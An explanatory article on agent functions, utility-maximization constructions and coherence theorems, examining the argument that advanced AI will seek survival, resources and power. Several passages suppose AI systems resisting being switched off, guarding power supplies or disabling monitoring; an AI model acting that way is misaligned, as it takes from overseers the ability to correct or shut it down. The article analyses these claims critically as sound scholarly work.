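# Agent Functions and Goal-Directedness in Arguments about AI Risk

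## What an agent function is, and the argument in question

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Researchers use the word for robots, game-playing programs and, in recent years, language models that carry out tasks on a computer. In ordinary speech, the word usually has a narrower meaning, a person or animal that acts to achieve its aims. People use both meanings when they discuss whether advanced AI could be dangerous. A common worry is that advanced AI systems will try to stop people from switching them off, and will gather money, computing power or influence, because staying on and having such resources are useful to anything that has a goal. How justified this worry is depends partly on which meaning of "agent" fits the systems.

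The technical sense comes mainly from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook first published in 1995.

### Percepts, functions and programs

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig count as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators (motors, a screen, a network connection). A *percept* is what the agent perceives at a given instant. Its *percept sequence* is everything it has perceived so far. What the agent does now may depend on the whole of that sequence, but it cannot depend on anything the agent has not perceived. So a list that gives the action for every possible percept sequence leaves almost nothing to add about the agent's behaviour. That list is the *agent function*. The usual notation, as in Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set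 of slides adapted from the book, is

f : P* → A

where P is the set of possible percepts, P* the set of all finite sequences of them, and A the set of actions.

The *agent program* is the code or mechanism that produces this behaviour in a physical machine. Russell and Norvig insist on distinguishing it from the agent function, which describes the agent from outside. An experimenter could in principle write down the function by trying every percept sequence and noting the response.

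Their standard illustration is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, either of which may be dirty. The machine perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, which makes four possible percepts. It can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. One simple agent function has it suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. As a table, it begins like this:

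| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| A clean | Right |
| A dirty | Suck |
| B clean | Left |
| B dirty | Suck |
| A clean, then A clean | Right |
| A clean, then A dirty | Suck |

Very different programs can produce this one function. A machine could store the table and look up the right row each time. It could also run three lines of code that ignore everything except the latest percept, which cuts the number of cases from 4 to the power of the sequence's length to just four. A stored table is impractical for any task much harder than the two-square one. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) puts the table for an agent that only plays chess at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. Because the function is the same whichever program runs, we can't tell from the function alone whether the machine looks up its actions, follows a rule or plans ahead.

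### How little the definition excludes

The vacuum world is small enough that we can count its agent functions. Suppose the machine runs for three steps. There are 4 percept sequences of length one, 4² = 16 of length two and 4³ = 64 of length three, so the table has 84 rows. Any of the four actions can go in any row, so there are 4⁸⁴, or about 3.7 × 10⁵⁰, different tables, each of which is an agent function.

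Hardly any of them would make the machine clean well. If both squares start dirty and the machine starts on A, three actions are just enough to clean both, and only in the order suck, right, suck. In a table filled in at random, each of the three rows that matter has a one-in-four chance of holding the correct action, so one table in 64 succeeds. A machine that starts on B uses three other rows, so only one table in 64 × 64 = 4,096 works from both starting points. The failures include a table with "do nothing" in all 84 rows and a vast number that cannot be described more briefly than by listing their rows. Some rows cover sequences that cannot occur, such as perceiving A clean and then A dirty when clean squares stay clean.

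The definition puts almost no condition on behaviour. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser observed in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then "every program is an agent". Lecture slides for one university course, *Agents*, describe an agent as "Something that does stuff" and list thermostats and Google Maps among the examples.

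Russell and Norvig present the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts the world into agents and everything else. They say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving the percept sequence "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. In the 1995 edition, they make the same point with a clock, a degenerate agent whose percept sequence is empty. Their caution is about when the description is useful, and the calculator and the clock still satisfy the definition.

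The breadth is deliberate. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a more formal treatment by Russell and Subramanian, begins from what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". This is a sensible starting point for comparing designs. It lets Russell and Subramanian treat planning and reasoning as means to acting well, which a design may or may not need, and it leaves room for researchers who believe that machines can act well without either.

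For other purposes, people have wanted a stricter definition. Franklin and Graesser proposed that an autonomous agent must also act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails their test because it runs once and stops, and its output does not normally change its later input. They admit that a thermostat passes. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) is stricter still, requiring a lasting effect on the environment, some maintained record of the environment's state, and goal-directed behaviour that involves planning over several steps. Simple input–output mappings do not qualify. Bent bases this partly on Russell and Norvig, crediting them with a description of agents as autonomous, persistent, adaptable systems that "create and pursue goals". That description is in the introductory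 chapter of their textbook's 2021 edition, and their broad definition is in the next chapter, so a careful reader could take either sense of the word from the book.

On the *input–output reading*, an agent is anything that an agent function can describe, including a calculator. On the *goal-pursuit reading*, an agent is a system that steers towards some outcomes across varied circumstances.

### Acting well by a standard, and having a goal

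The textbook's definition of rationality does not by itself connect the two readings, although the textbook is mostly about *rational* agents and rational behaviour sounds purposeful.

Russell and Norvig define rationality relative to a *performance measure*, a rule that scores any sequence of states the environment might go through. For each percept sequence, a rational agent selects the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and any built-in knowledge. Suppose the measure awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, and the machine knows the layout but not where the dirt is. The simple vacuum cleaner is then rational, because no other agent has a higher expected score. If the measure also subtracts a point for every move, the same behaviour is irrational. Once the floor is clean, the machine keeps moving between the two squares and earns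 one point a step, when it could earn two by standing still. A measure that rewards the amount of dirt collected is worse than either of these, because the best policy under it is to clean up the dirt, dump it on the floor and clean it up again.

Rationality in this sense is a relation between an agent function and a measure, and the measure comes from a person. In the 1995 edition, Russell and Norvig describe the measure as something that outside observers impose, and they add in a footnote that the goals need not be represented inside the agent. Their example is a calculator's square-root function, which is close to ideal by the obvious measure because it is accurate to fifteen decimal places, though nothing inside it represents that measure. According to *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, student notes that closely follow the 2021 edition, machines "do not have desires and preferences of their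 own", and the performance measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the users.

The textbook's "goal-based agent" is one candidate for a machine that has a goal in some sense of its own. At a junction, a goal-based automated taxi uses a stored description of its destination and a model of how the world changes, both by itself and through the taxi's actions, to select the turn that the model predicts will lead there. A reflex taxi has only rules, such as "if the car in front is braking, brake". On a dry road with familiar traffic, an observer might not be able to tell the two apart. When it rains, the goal-based taxi can revise its estimate of how well its brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour adjusts, whereas someone has to rewrite the reflex taxi's rules one by one. A new destination likewise requires a single change to the goal-based taxi but a new set of rules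 for the reflex taxi.

The difference shows up when circumstances change. Russell and Norvig give the example of a dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. An observer of an undisturbed beetle would say it was trying to seal the nest. Evolution certainly favoured the behaviour because it seals nests, but the beetle's own machinery does not steer it towards a sealed nest when the usual sequence is interrupted.

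A designer can likewise have a goal that the machine lacks. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot whose makers programmed it to attack enemies in blue uniforms, but which holograms and colour-inverting lenses can fool. The essay argues that saying the robot has the goal of minimizing blue confuses levels, because the makers had a goal but gave the robot only the behaviour, making it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A goal can still count as the machine's if it came from someone else, and Franklin and Graesser allow for an agenda that was designed in. The test is whether the machine uses the goal to guide its actions.

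### Utility and instrumental drives

Plain goals divide outcomes into achieved and not achieved, which is too crude for most decisions. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and a higher number means that the outcome is more preferred. Where an action could lead to several outcomes, its *expected utility* is the average of their utilities, weighted by how probable each one is:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

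Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a, and U(o) is the utility of o. Suppose a taxi's utility function gives 10 to arriving on time by a free road, 8 to arriving on time by a toll road, and 0 to arriving late. The toll road is certain to get the taxi there on time, so its expected utility is 8. The free road has a 30% chance of a jam that would make the taxi late, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and a utility-maximizing taxi takes the toll road. If the chance of a jam falls to 10%, the free road's expected utility rises to 9 and the taxi takes it instead.

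The term "utility function" needs as much care as "agent". A program may contain a utility function and compute with it, as this taxi does, or an observer may find that a utility function fits the program's behaviour. The second finding is much weaker, because a short proof shows that any behaviour fits some utility function. Russell and Norvig make this distinction when they note that their vacuum program is rational but has "no idea what its utility function is".

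An *instrumental drive* is a tendency to seek something because it helps with many different goals. For example, a taxi needs fuel whether it is going to the airport, the station or the coast. Someone who knew only that a taxi had a distant destination and planned competently could predict that it would refuel when the tank ran low. The textbook's taxi may have a built-in rule to fill up unless the tank is at least half full. The prediction succeeds for that taxi too, but because a programmer foresaw the need for fuel. Without such a rule, a taxi would refuel only if it worked out that it needed fuel to reach its destination. Discussions of AI risk are mainly about this last kind of case, with survival, resources and power in place of fuel. *Power* here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which need not include power over people.

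### The argument and its two readings

In schematic form, the argument that these definitions bear on has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI systems are agents.
2. Agents pursue goals.
3. Survival, resources and power help with most goals.
4. So advanced AI systems will seek survival, resources and power.

The argument may commit *equivocation* on the word "agent", using it in one sense at one step and in a different sense at another. A stock example of equivocation is "Feathers are light; nothing light is dark; so no feather is dark." The first premise is true if "light" means "not heavy", and the second is true if it means "pale", but neither sense makes both premises true, and the conclusion is false.

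On the input–output reading, premise 1 is trivially true. An advanced AI system receives inputs and produces outputs, so an agent function describes it. An agent function also describes a payroll program, so the premise doesn't depend on the system being advanced. Premise 2, however, is false on this reading. The calculator and a vacuum cleaner that does nothing in all 84 rows of its table are both agents in this sense, and neither pursues anything.

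An equally loose definition of "goal" could save premise 2, since the calculator would then be pursuing the goal of displaying "4" after "2 + 2 =", but it would make premise 3 harder to defend. Money and computing power don't help the calculator display "4" at the right moment, and if any pattern of behaviour counts as pursuing a goal, it is no longer obvious that survival or resources help with most goals.

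If "agent" means something that pursues goals, premise 2 is true by definition and premise 1 is the one that needs support. Premise 1 then means that advanced AI systems steer towards certain outcomes across varied circumstances. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how particular machines behave or will behave, so a definition cannot establish it. Suppose someone accepts premise 1 because the textbook calls every such system an agent, and premise 2 because agents in the ordinary sense have goals. Both premises are then true, but they use "agent" in different senses, so the conclusion does not follow.

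Developers try to build systems that score well on some measure, so advanced systems may be rational agents in the textbook's sense. That would not repair the argument, because a rational agent need not pursue goals. The simple vacuum cleaner is rational by a reasonable measure and consists of three rules. The difficulty of the environment may be a better reason to expect goals. Russell and Norvig point out that simple rules break down once a machine cannot see everything relevant to its choice, and that stored goals and models make a machine far more flexible. If scoring well across many hard and changing environments takes something like a goal-based design, that is a reason to expect advanced systems to have one. But the argument then depends on a substantive further premise about which designs succeed and which ones training produces.

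Even if premise 1 is true, it may not be enough to show that a system will seek power, because systems can pursue goals to different degrees. Franklin and Graesser's thermostat senses a room, acts on it continually and has an agenda of sorts, but we don't expect it to secure its own electricity supply. A system with goals will seek power only if it can take actions that would bring it resources or protect it, and something makes it select those actions, whether a model that connects them to its goal or training that rewarded them.

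The fact that companies now sell products called agents doesn't settle premise 1 either. Bent quotes the AI company Anthropic's 2024 definition of agents as systems where language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". This definition concerns whether the model or a fixed script decides the next step of a task. Premise 1 requires systems that keep steering towards the same outcome when their instructions, tools or surroundings change, and a system can fit Anthropic's definition without doing that.

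## Why any behaviour maximizes some utility function

People who worry about advanced AI often call it a utility maximizer, which sounds like a stronger claim than calling it an agent. A payroll program is an agent in the textbook's broad sense, but few people would say it maximizes anything. How much stronger the claim is depends on which utility functions count. If utility can depend on everything a system has observed and done, then every system maximizes some utility function, and the proof takes a few lines.

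### The construction

A *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given time. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take after each history, so it is much the same thing as an agent function. Take any policy, call it π, and define a utility function for single steps:

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h

U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

The total utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its steps. No step is worth more than 1, so no policy can score more than T in a run of T steps. The policy π scores exactly T however the environment responds, so it maximizes U. Any policy that has some chance of acting differently from π during the run has an expected score below T.

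The proof does not depend on what π does. The vacuum cleaner with "do nothing" in all 84 rows of its table scores 3 out of 3 on the function that rewards doing nothing, and every other table for that machine also scores 3 out of 3 on its own function. U is useless for prediction because writing it down requires already knowing what the system does after every history.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that even a robot that just twitches maximizes some utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to his essay, accepts this part of his argument and extends it to every object in the universe. Each object perfectly maximizes the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any other consequences. According to the reply, explaining the robot's behaviour this way is as bad as explaining an event by saying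 that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

A robot that wants to twitch as much as possible has a reason to guard its power supply and to stop people from switching it off, because it can't twitch once it stops working. Shah's robot, by contrast, could be a random-number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns maximum utility to stopping at exactly that moment. Both robots maximize a utility function, but only the first has any reason to protect itself. So the fact that a system maximizes some utility function can't alone support a prediction that it will resist being switched off.

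The proof assumed that π picks one definite action after each history, but this robot acts randomly. One option is to count the random number as something the robot observes. Its policy is then definite, since the number determines which way it twitches, and the proof still applies. If the number stays outside the history, a utility function that gives 1 to every twitch the robot might make still makes its behaviour optimal, but a robot that always twitches to the left does equally well. No utility function over histories can make the random robot strictly better than every robot with a definite policy, because its expected utility is an average over the definite policies it might end up following, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

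### Runs that can end early

The proof also assumed that every run lasts the same number of steps, so it can fail when an action ends the run. Suppose a run lasts at most ten steps, and a robot's policy is to press its own off switch at the first step and, if it is still on after that, to twitch at every later step. A robot that follows the policy scores 1 and switches off. A robot that twitches at the first step loses that point but can then follow the policy for nine more steps and score 9, so the policy does not maximize U.

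The utility function was meant to fit a robot that turns itself off, but it rewards a robot that stays on. It gives points at each step, so a robot that runs for more steps gets more points. The argument for an instrumental drive to survive uses the same reasoning, but here the reward for staying on comes from a carelessly defined function and has nothing to do with the robot.

One fix is to set utility to 0 from the first deviation onward. Let U(h, a) be 1 if a and every earlier action in h are the ones π would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The robot that twitches at the first step now scores 0 in total, while the robot that switches itself off scores 1. More generally, a policy that departs from π scores the same as π until that step and nothing afterwards, while π scores at least one more point. Another fix is to keep the original U but give each step a third of the weight of the step before.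 All later steps together are then worth at most half as much as the present one (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2), so they can never make up for the loss from a deviation.

Shah cites an earlier paper for the construction, and that version already includes the permanent penalty. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether any reward function could make an AI system behave as its user intends. They define H as the set of histories in which the system behaves well, without faults such as resisting its off switch or disabling its monitoring. If H is not empty, they argue, a suitable reward function exists. This function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its whole history so far belongs to H. The version for a single policy π restricts H to the histories that π can produce. A history that has left this set can never return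 to it, so one deviation ends the rewards.

Leike and colleagues welcomed the breadth of the result because it meant that nothing in principle rules out a reward function for good behaviour. They then raise practical questions, such as whether a learned reward model could represent this function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data. But the same proof also provides reward functions for bad and pointless behaviour, so we learn little about a system from knowing that its behaviour maximizes some reward function.

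### What utility may range over

The construction works because utility can depend on the actions themselves. A *state-based* utility function depends only on the state of the world, not on the actions that led to it, and is much harder to fit to arbitrary behaviour.

Suppose a machine is always in one of two states, A or B, and at each step it can stay or switch. Its policy is "always switch". The machine starts in A, each step that ends in A is worth 1, each step that ends in B is worth 0, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Always staying gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10, while always switching gives 0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 + …, or about 4.7. If B is worth more than A, the best policy is to switch once and then stay in B. "Always switch" is optimal only if A and B are worth the same, and in that case every other policy is optimal too.

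| Policy | State values that make it the only best policy |
|---|---|
| Stay in A, switch when in B | A worth more than B |
| Switch when in A, stay in B | B worth more than A |
| Always stay | None |
| Always switch | None |

For each of the four behaviours, some utility function over histories makes it uniquely best. For example, "always switch" is uniquely best under a function that awards a point for every switch.

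The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. Over ten steps from A, the machine can act in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways. A state-based utility function of this kind can single out only two of them: staying ten times, or switching once and then staying nine times. A utility function over histories can single out any of the 1,024. So the claim that this machine maximizes a utility function fits every possible behaviour if histories are allowed, but very few if only the two states count and their values differ. The values have to differ because every policy maximizes a function that gives the same number to everything.

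How much the restriction to states rules out depends on how finely we describe them. If we split A into "A, having just switched" and "A, having just stayed", do the same for B, and assign 1 to the two states that follow a switch, utility depends only on the state and "always switch" is uniquely best again. The actions of real machines also leave traces, such as worn motors, drained batteries and log entries. A complete physical description of the world at one moment would contain traces of much of what happened before. The restriction matters only when the states are coarse enough to leave most of those traces out.

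Coarse states also leave out things that people care about. Someone who wants to climb a mountain doesn't get what she wants if a helicopter takes her to the summit. It may be reasonable to assume that a particular AI system cares only about coarsely described results, but that assumption doesn't follow from the mathematics of utility.

### Telling options apart

Philosophers met this problem earlier in the theory of human choice. Decision theory requires preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If someone instead prefers Z to X, no utility function fits their preferences, because X would need a higher number than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

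The philosopher John Broome has an example about a man called Maurice. Offered Rome or mountaineering, Maurice chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him. Offered Rome or staying at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. Offered mountaineering or staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to go in a circle. But Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down a mountain is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. With four options in place of three, the numbers work:

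| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 1 |

Maurice's reply is sensible, because cowardice is something a person might care about. But anyone can defend any pattern of choices in the same way. In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier argues that behaviour alone could never reveal intransitive preferences. The choices that seem to form a circle happen at different times and against different alternatives, so the Y that someone picked on one occasion is never the same Y that she turned down on another. Dreier calls this way of dividing up options fine individuation, and he warns that it "threatens to trivialize the axioms". The step from states to histories is also a case of fine individuation.

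Dreier and Broome propose different ways to supply the missing constraint. Dreier would, roughly, ask the person whether she was distinguishing the options in that way. If she wasn't, her preferences are inconsistent, but the evidence for this includes her answer as well as her choices. Broome would count two options as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, and Broome uses it to argue against moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself and only combinations of preferences can be. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the view against him. According to the paper, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice captures everything relevant to the person choosing, and does not address whether the description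 is legitimate.

Either way, someone has to decide what counts as the same option before the axioms can rule anything out. An essay from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applies this to the twitching robot, which might be "a creature of more refined tastes" that cares about whole histories. If such tastes are allowed, the essay says, "any behavior might conceivably be what a creature wants". Dreier's remedy is also awkward for machines, because a twitching robot can't answer questions about how it divides up its options. An observer would have to look inside it, and then the agent program would matter rather than the agent function.

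### Separating goals from planning

So far the observer has assumed that the system is good at getting what it wants. People make mistakes, and allowing for them makes it even harder to infer goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person's behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function and a hidden planner. The *reward function* R scores each action in each state. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees the policy π = p(R) and tries to recover p and R.

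Without further assumptions, an observer can't infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, if only by ignoring the reward function and always outputting the policy. More observation does not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action.

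An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function together. Consider a man who buys a lottery ticket every week. A sensible account is that he wants money and overrates his chances. Three other accounts fit equally well:

- He wants nothing at all, and his planner just outputs "buy a ticket every week".
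- He wants to do exactly what he does, and he plans perfectly. His reward function gives 1 to the action his policy takes and 0 to every other action, which is the U(h, a) construction again with states in place of histories.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does, and his planner always picks the worst action available.

None of these three accounts is much longer than the simplest one that fits. A program that specifies any suitable planner and reward function can compute the man's policy from them, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three. This part is a proof, provided those extra lines are short in the chosen programming language. A similar argument shows that the sensible account has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which the man wants to be poor and his planner reverses his goal before pursuing it. His behaviour stays the same because the reward function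 and the planner both change sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments but no proof, that the sensible account is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that cultures differ in what they judge rational, and that thousands of years of study have not produced a simple method for separating people's goals from their errors. These considerations suggest that the sensible account is complicated, but they don't establish that it is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If people do work by pursuing goals with a flawed planner, the shortest program may work that way too, and the degenerate accounts would then be slightly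 longer than the sensible one. The same kind of argument would also count against using simplicity in physics, where a "law" that just lists every event fits the evidence perfectly.

The sign-flipped account remains a problem despite these doubts. Even if the sensible account is the shortest, its exact opposite is at most a few lines of code longer, and that difference is a weak basis for deciding whether someone wants to be rich or poor. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

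### What the system would have done

One reply is that this argument considers only what systems actually do. Any short record of behaviour fits many goals, but a goal that fits what the system would do in every possible circumstance seems much harder to find. Taking away the dung beetle's ball, for instance, showed that the beetle was following a routine.

The reply describes the beetle correctly but is wrong about the proof. The policy π covers every history, including those that never occur, so U fits the beetle's behaviour with or without the ball. Changing the environment makes no difference, since following π scores 1 at every step however the world responds. If the beetle goes through the motions of plugging its nest when it has no ball, U assigns a 1 to those motions in that situation.

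Excluding policies that no physical machine could carry out doesn't help much either. This would rule out an irregular policy for a rich environment if it needed a lookup table larger than the universe, as it might. But it wouldn't rule out the twitching robot or the vacuum cleaner that does nothing, which are among the easiest machines to build.

Full counterfactual behaviour can test a particular utility function, or a restricted class of them, that someone has specified beforehand. For example, someone who sees the two-state machine switch from B to A might propose that it wants to be in A. That one observation can't refute the proposal, but learning that the machine also switches when it starts in A does, provided the machine is competent and "A" means only that state. Another test is to swap the wiring, so that the "stay" button switches the state and the "switch" button leaves it unchanged.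 A competent machine that wants to be in A, and can tell that the wiring has changed, will press different buttons from before, while a machine whose policy is to press the same button every time will keep pressing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an earlier result about observers who can assume that a system acts optimally. Such an observer can resolve many of the ambiguities about the system's reward function by watching it under every possible set of rules for how actions change the world. This can fail when the system's competence is in doubt. The machine that keeps pressing the same button may not care about A, or it may want to be in A and plan badly, and an observer can't tell which from the button presses alone.

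## What coherence arguments add

Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult in large part because we don't know how competent the system is. Coherence arguments assume competence and aim to show that an agent that serves its own preferences well, whatever they are, must choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. Since advanced AI will presumably be competent, some people conclude that it will be a utility maximizer, and therefore predict that it will pursue goals and seek power.

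### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known piece of mathematics here is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about choices between *lotteries*. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a quince is a lottery, and so is a pear for certain. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
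- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers an apple to a pear, it also prefers a coin flip between an apple and a quince to a coin flip between a pear and a quince. The same holds for any other probability and any other third prize.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a quince, it will give up the pear for a gamble between apple and quince when the chance of the apple is high enough, and keep the pear when that chance is low enough.

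An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

We can find the numbers by asking the agent about gambles. We set the quince's utility to 0 and the apple's to 1, which is as arbitrary as choosing the zero and the unit of a temperature scale. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting a pear for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a quince. The pear's utility is then 0.7. We can now predict choices we never asked about. A coin flip between an apple and a pear has an expected utility of 0.85, and an 80% chance of an apple with a 20% chance of a quince has 0.8, so the agent prefers the coin flip.

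Shah treats the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. With ten possible outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers settle every choice. The axioms don't restrict what the ten numbers are. Dreier, the philosopher who warned about fine individuation, thinks it is misleading to say that decision theory tells people to maximize expected utility, because anyone who obeys the axioms is already doing so and anyone who breaks them has no utility function to maximize.

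### A money pump

The usual argument that a competent agent would obey the axioms is that it would otherwise lose things it values. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers.

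| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Apple | $1.00 |
| 1 | Apple and 1 cent | Quince | $0.99 |
| 2 | Quince and 1 cent | Pear | $0.98 |
| 3 | Pear and 1 cent | Apple | $0.97 |

After three trades the agent has an apple again and is three cents poorer. It approved of every trade, and its preferences give it no reason to stop. If the offers keep coming, it completes the cycle 33 times, makes one more trade, and ends up with a quince and no money. It could have had a quince and 99 cents by stopping after the first trade.

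Decision theorists call such a series of trades a *money pump*. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning another available strategy would have been better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses examples like this one to argue that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent to us. If people can foresee a violation of the axioms that leads to plainly self-defeating behaviour, strong enough optimization should already have removed it. We should therefore not expect to predict where such an agent will violate the axioms. This is compatible with violations too subtle for us to notice. Yudkowsky also allows that a cognitively powerful agent might not be highly optimized in the relevant sense.

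### Avoiding losses without being coherent

The fruit example shows that circular preferences can lead to losses. It doesn't show that an agent has to satisfy all four axioms to avoid such losses. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows this, although many writers on AI safety have said or implied that one does.

People cite several theorems in coherence arguments. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying its axioms can be represented by a utility function, but it does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting these arguments. It shows that an agent avoids dominated policies only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities,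 but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. It is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars each, and adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. It may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg may still not make it prefer the egg. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules it out. The agent still has to choose when offered the egg or the album, but it can choose arbitrarily without regarding them as equally good.

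An agent with gaps in its preferences is vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the agent holds the egg and a dollar. Someone offers the album in exchange, and the agent may accept, since it has no preference between the two. Then someone offers the egg without the dollar for the album, and the agent may accept again. It now has only the egg, when it could have kept the dollar too.

Unlike the fruit trader, this agent is free to refuse. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album. He argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump of this kind without requiring it to act against a preference. The argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences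 are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. If an agent loses money because it didn't foresee a trade, the fault is in its knowledge and not necessarily in its preferences.

If Thornley is right about completeness, the other three axioms are in some doubt too. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four axioms in a 2022 book, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

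Thornley concludes that an agent with gaps cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. This is consistent with the proof that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because the two results concern different kinds of utility function. If the agent will sometimes swap the egg and dollar for the album, and at other times the album for the egg, then no numbers for the three prizes fit its choices. The album would have to be worth at least as much as the egg and dollar, and the egg alone at least as much as the album, so the egg alone would have to be worth at least as much as the egg and dollar. A utility function over histories can still fit, because it can give the album one value after the agent has turned down the egg and dollar and another value at other times.

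Shah replied with a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can pump money out of it. If it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, then it would not go from Z back to X, even for free. Shah considered this a coherence theorem because it follows from the absence of money pumps. Thornley agreed that it is a theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah then granted that no coherence theorem exists under Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd. He said that every theorem has assumptions and that an English summary can't be expected to list them all. He also noted that his own theorem assumes completeness, because an agent with a price for every swap can compare everything. By the end they agreed about what the theorems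 prove, and their main remaining disagreement was whether earlier writers had made an error.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument that AI systems with roughly human-level abilities or better will avoid exploitation, meaning trades that guarantee a loss, and will therefore act as if they maximize expected utility. He grants more than Thornley does, accepting that exploitation arguments exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but he points out that nobody has produced one for continuity.

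The nearest thing to a money pump against agents that violate continuity involves an agent that regards some disaster as so bad that it will accept no risk of it for an ordinary benefit. The agent will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of the disaster, a one-in-a-billion risk, or any smaller risk. These payments may look foolish, but each one reduces the risk, so the agent is not guaranteed a loss. Bales gives the example of an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. Such a system would violate continuity, and he sees no easy way for an adversary to profit from that. A swindler could offer it a tiny chance of preventing infinite suffering for £100, but the system would have to consider other uses of the money, and one of them would probably offer a better chance.

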